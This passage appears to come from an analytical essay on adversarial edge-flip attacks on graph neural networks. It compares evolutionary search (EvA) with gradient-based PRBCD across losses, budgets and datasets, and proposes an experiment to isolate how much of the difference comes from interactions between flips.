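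Geisler and colleagues also describe a good loss for a global attack. Its slope should be zero for misclassified nodes and, among correctly classified nodes, steepest near the decision boundary. They prove that attacking nodes in order of slope, steepest first, then causes as many errors as possible, provided that the attacked nodes' receptive fields don't overlap and that the number of flips a node needs depends only on its margin and increases with it. If five nodes need 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 flips and the budget is six, starting with the easiest nodes causes three errors, while starting with the hardest causes two.

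The assumption about receptive fields rules out interactions between flips aimed at different nodes, so a better loss can make an attack much stronger just by improving how it divides the budget among nodes. In Geisler and colleagues' tests on Pubmed, a greedy gradient attack did at least twice as much damage when they used masked cross-entropy, which counts only correctly classified nodes.

The same masked loss hardly helped PGD. Once a node is misclassified, its flips stop receiving gradient, and the projection onto the budget can shrink their values until the node is classified correctly again. Some nodes oscillate around the decision boundary this way. The tanh-margin avoids this by still rewarding the attack for pushing a node slightly past the boundary. Accuracy has the same sharp cut-off as the masked loss, but EvA can optimize it without this problem because its candidates contain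 only complete flips, so there are no fractional values to shrink.

### Search and PRBCD with the same loss

The cross-entropy rows compare search using a poor loss with PRBCD using a good one, so they don't show that gradients beat search when both use the same loss. If cross-entropy halved PRBCD's damage on CoraML at a 5% budget, PRBCD would leave accuracy at about 73.8%, making it a slightly weaker attack than search with targeted mutation, which leaves accuracy at 72.52%.

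Akhondzadeh and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving EvA the same loss that PRBCD uses, the tanh-margin, as its fitness. EvA did much better with it than with cross-entropy and slightly worse than with accuracy. They plot these results without listing the scores, but EvA's lead with accuracy is 13.5 points at a 5% budget, so a slightly worse result would preserve most of that lead. They conclude that the quality of the loss is not the only reason for EvA's success, which seems right.

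Even with the same loss, PRBCD works with fractional edges and then rounds them, so the remaining gap could come from curvature error or rounding as well as from interactions.

The choice of candidate edges explains little of the lead at small budgets but more at large ones. With accuracy as the fitness and unrestricted mutation, the search beats PRBCD by 12.5 points at a 5% budget, compared with 13.5 for the full EvA. At 10%, the lead without targeted mutation is 10.2 points, compared with 16.5. (EvA also restricts its initial population, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues don't specify whether every version in the component table does so.)

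Targeted mutation probably matters more at a 10% budget because the search has to improve longer lists of flips while fewer useful targets remain. After EvA's 10% attack, about 118 of the 281 attacked nodes are still classified correctly. Only about one in twelve random node pairs includes one of these nodes, so unrestricted mutation would waste most of its proposals.

### Divide and conquer on a large graph

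On Ogbn-Arxiv, EvA lowers accuracy much more when it attacks subsets of nodes in turn than when it optimises all the flips together. With a 5% budget, accuracy is 65.18% after attacking all nodes at once and 51.60% after attacking 98 subsets in turn. With a 10% budget, the results are 63.51% and 47.56%. On CoraML, dividing the nodes made no useful difference.

This is some evidence against the idea that EvA's advantage comes from planning flips jointly. Losing the interactions between subsets seems to weaken the attack much less than searching a huge space all at once does.

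A rough calculation shows why the undivided search performs poorly. If the attacked nodes were a random sample of the graph, a 5% budget would allow about 29,000 flips. At a mutation rate of 1%, each new candidate would receive about 290 random flips and would be scored only on their combined effect, so a few good flips could easily go unnoticed among hundreds of useless ones. With 98 subsets, each subset's list has about 290 flips and mutation changes about three of them, so a good flip has a much better chance of being selected. The undivided search would have this problem even if no two flips interacted.

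The divided search may also have used much more computation. It evaluates about 1.3 million candidates. Akhondzadeh and colleagues don't give the population size for the undivided search, but 45 candidates at each of the usual 500 steps would be only 22,500 evaluations. The benefit of smaller search spaces is therefore hard to separate from the benefit of more evaluations.

PRBCD may also gain from the same strategy partly because it uses more computation, running 500 steps for every subset. When its block was increased from 3 million to 10 million node pairs, the most that fit in memory, it was still weaker than either attack with subsets. The larger block covers only 0.07% of the graph's 14.3 billion pairs. Both attacks seem to be limited mainly by how much of the graph they can explore.

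### Computing effort and local optima

On Pubmed, extra computation helped EvA more than PRBCD. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran EvA with populations of 32 to 4,096 candidates for up to 1,000 steps. Larger populations helped most, followed by more steps, and targeted mutation helped at every population size. Increasing PRBCD's block from 500 node pairs to 4 million had little effect, as did running it for more steps. The two attacks performed about equally when each ran for the same short time, so at least some of EvA's lead on Pubmed depends on its longer search.

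Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest that PRBCD gets stuck in local optima, meaning sets of flips that no small adjustment improves, while the genetic algorithm explores more widely and escapes them. The scaling results fit this explanation, because gradient ascent gains nothing from more steps once it has settled at a local optimum, whereas the genetic algorithm can keep trying new combinations.

But a gradient attack can get stuck even without interactions, because of curvature alone. In the simplified two-layer score, suppose the target's own value is +1.5, but its existing neighbours keep its label correct. Linking the target to an otherwise unconnected node with value −0.5 changes the score by −a + 1.5a², where a is the weight of the new edge. The full edge (a = 1) raises the score by 0.5, but the slope at a = 0 is −1, so PGD would leave this edge at zero even if it were the only edge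 the attacker could change.

The tanh-margin loss can also cause an attacker to miss useful flips. Suppose a node's true class leads by 3 in the logits, and each of two flips would reduce this lead by 1.6. Either flip alone raises the loss by 0.11, but both together change the label and raise it by 1.19. At the start, the gradient predicts a gain of only 0.016 for each flip, so PRBCD is likely to choose others, whereas a search that happens to try both together measures the full gain. The flips' effects on the logits add, so they interact in the loss only because it is nearly flat for confident predictions.

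This might explain why the attacks place their flips differently. With a 10% budget, EvA used more flips than PRBCD on high-degree nodes and on nodes with a high margin on the clean graph. Both attacks concentrated on the same class, but EvA spread its flips more evenly over classes. Akhondzadeh and colleagues take this as evidence that EvA finds solutions that a greedy preference for weak nodes would miss.

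But there are simpler explanations for the pattern. EvA causes about 46 more errors than PRBCD at this budget, and an attack that causes more errors probably has to move on to harder nodes. Also, a high-margin node at one end of a flip may not be the victim, because linking a low-margin node to a high-margin node of another class can be a good way to mislead the low-margin one. Counting the flips each newly misclassified node received, and testing whether any one of them would have been enough, would help distinguish these explanations.

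Running PRBCD from many random starting points would test the local-optimum explanation more directly. If the best of 100 runs came close to EvA, poor starting points would explain much of the gap. Another test would start EvA from PRBCD's final flips and record whether it can improve them by changing one flip at a time or only by changing several together. Steady improvement from single changes would suggest misleading gradients or poor rounding. If EvA had to change several flips at once, that would suggest interactions.

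### An experiment that would isolate interactions

Every version of the search in the component table uses the joint loss, so none of them isolates the effect of interactions. An experiment could isolate it by running the same genetic algorithm several times with the same candidate edges, starting population and compute budget, changing only how it scores a set of flips. The basic comparison would be between the sum of single-flip effects and the joint loss. Two further scores would help identify the source of any difference.

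| Score for a set of flips | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|
| Sum of the gradients on the clean graph | Curvature and all interactions |
| Sum of the exact single-flip effects on the loss | All interactions |
| Loss computed after adding each flip's exact effects on every node's logits | Interactions inside the network |
| Loss measured with all the flips in place | Nothing |

A researcher would then apply the best set of flips from each search to the real graph and compare the model's accuracy. The difference in accuracy between using gradients and using exact single-flip effects would measure how much curvature error weakens the attack. Summing each flip's effect on the logits, instead of its effect on the loss, would restore the interactions that come from the maximum over classes and the shape of the loss. Any further gain from measuring the loss with all the flips applied together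 would come from interactions inside the network, such as new paths, degree normalisation and ReLU switching.

The earlier example with nodes p, q and s shows why the score based on logits is useful. Node q needs one flip to change its label and p needs two. An attacker who adds up single-flip effects on accuracy would choose three flips at q, expecting three errors but causing only one. An attacker who adds up the effects on the logits before checking the labels would correctly predict that two flips at p and one at q cause two errors. So an attacker can benefit from accounting for interactions in accuracy without knowing about interactions inside the network.

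All four searches should use the tanh-margin, because most single flips don't change accuracy, so the sum of their individual effects on it would give the search almost no guidance. On CoraML, EvA's targeting rule allows about 750,000 node pairs. Measuring each flip once would take about as many predictions as one and a half EvA runs, so the search using the joint loss should get the same number of extra predictions. Running the experiment in both the inductive and transductive settings could help show why EvA's transductive lead over PRBCD is only 6.2 points at a 5% budget.

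Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Without it, we can't reliably tell how much of the 13.5-point lead on CoraML comes from interactions. The ablations suggest that candidate edges account for about one point and the choice of accuracy over tanh-margin for a little more. The rest could come from any mix of interactions, curvature, rounding and computing effort.

### Combining gradients with search

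A hybrid attack could use gradients to propose flips and the joint loss to choose which sets to keep. In Example 1, random mutation is unlikely to find the missing partner of a useful pair on a large graph. But if a candidate already contains u–w, the slope of t–u on that candidate's graph is 3, so a gradient-guided mutation would probably add t–u. The search would still need another way to find u–w, because its slope on the clean graph is zero.

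Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest combining gradient and evolutionary search in future work. No such hybrid for test-time edge flips seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026, although new evolutionary attacks on graphs have appeared. *SOPA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses evolutionary optimisation to poison models that learn node representations without labels. GraphTextack, the node-adding attack by Ma and colleagues, uses a fitness function that combines the disruption of nearby predictions with influence over the whole graph. Neither paper tests whether any advantage of search over gradients in choosing edge flips comes from accounting for interactions.
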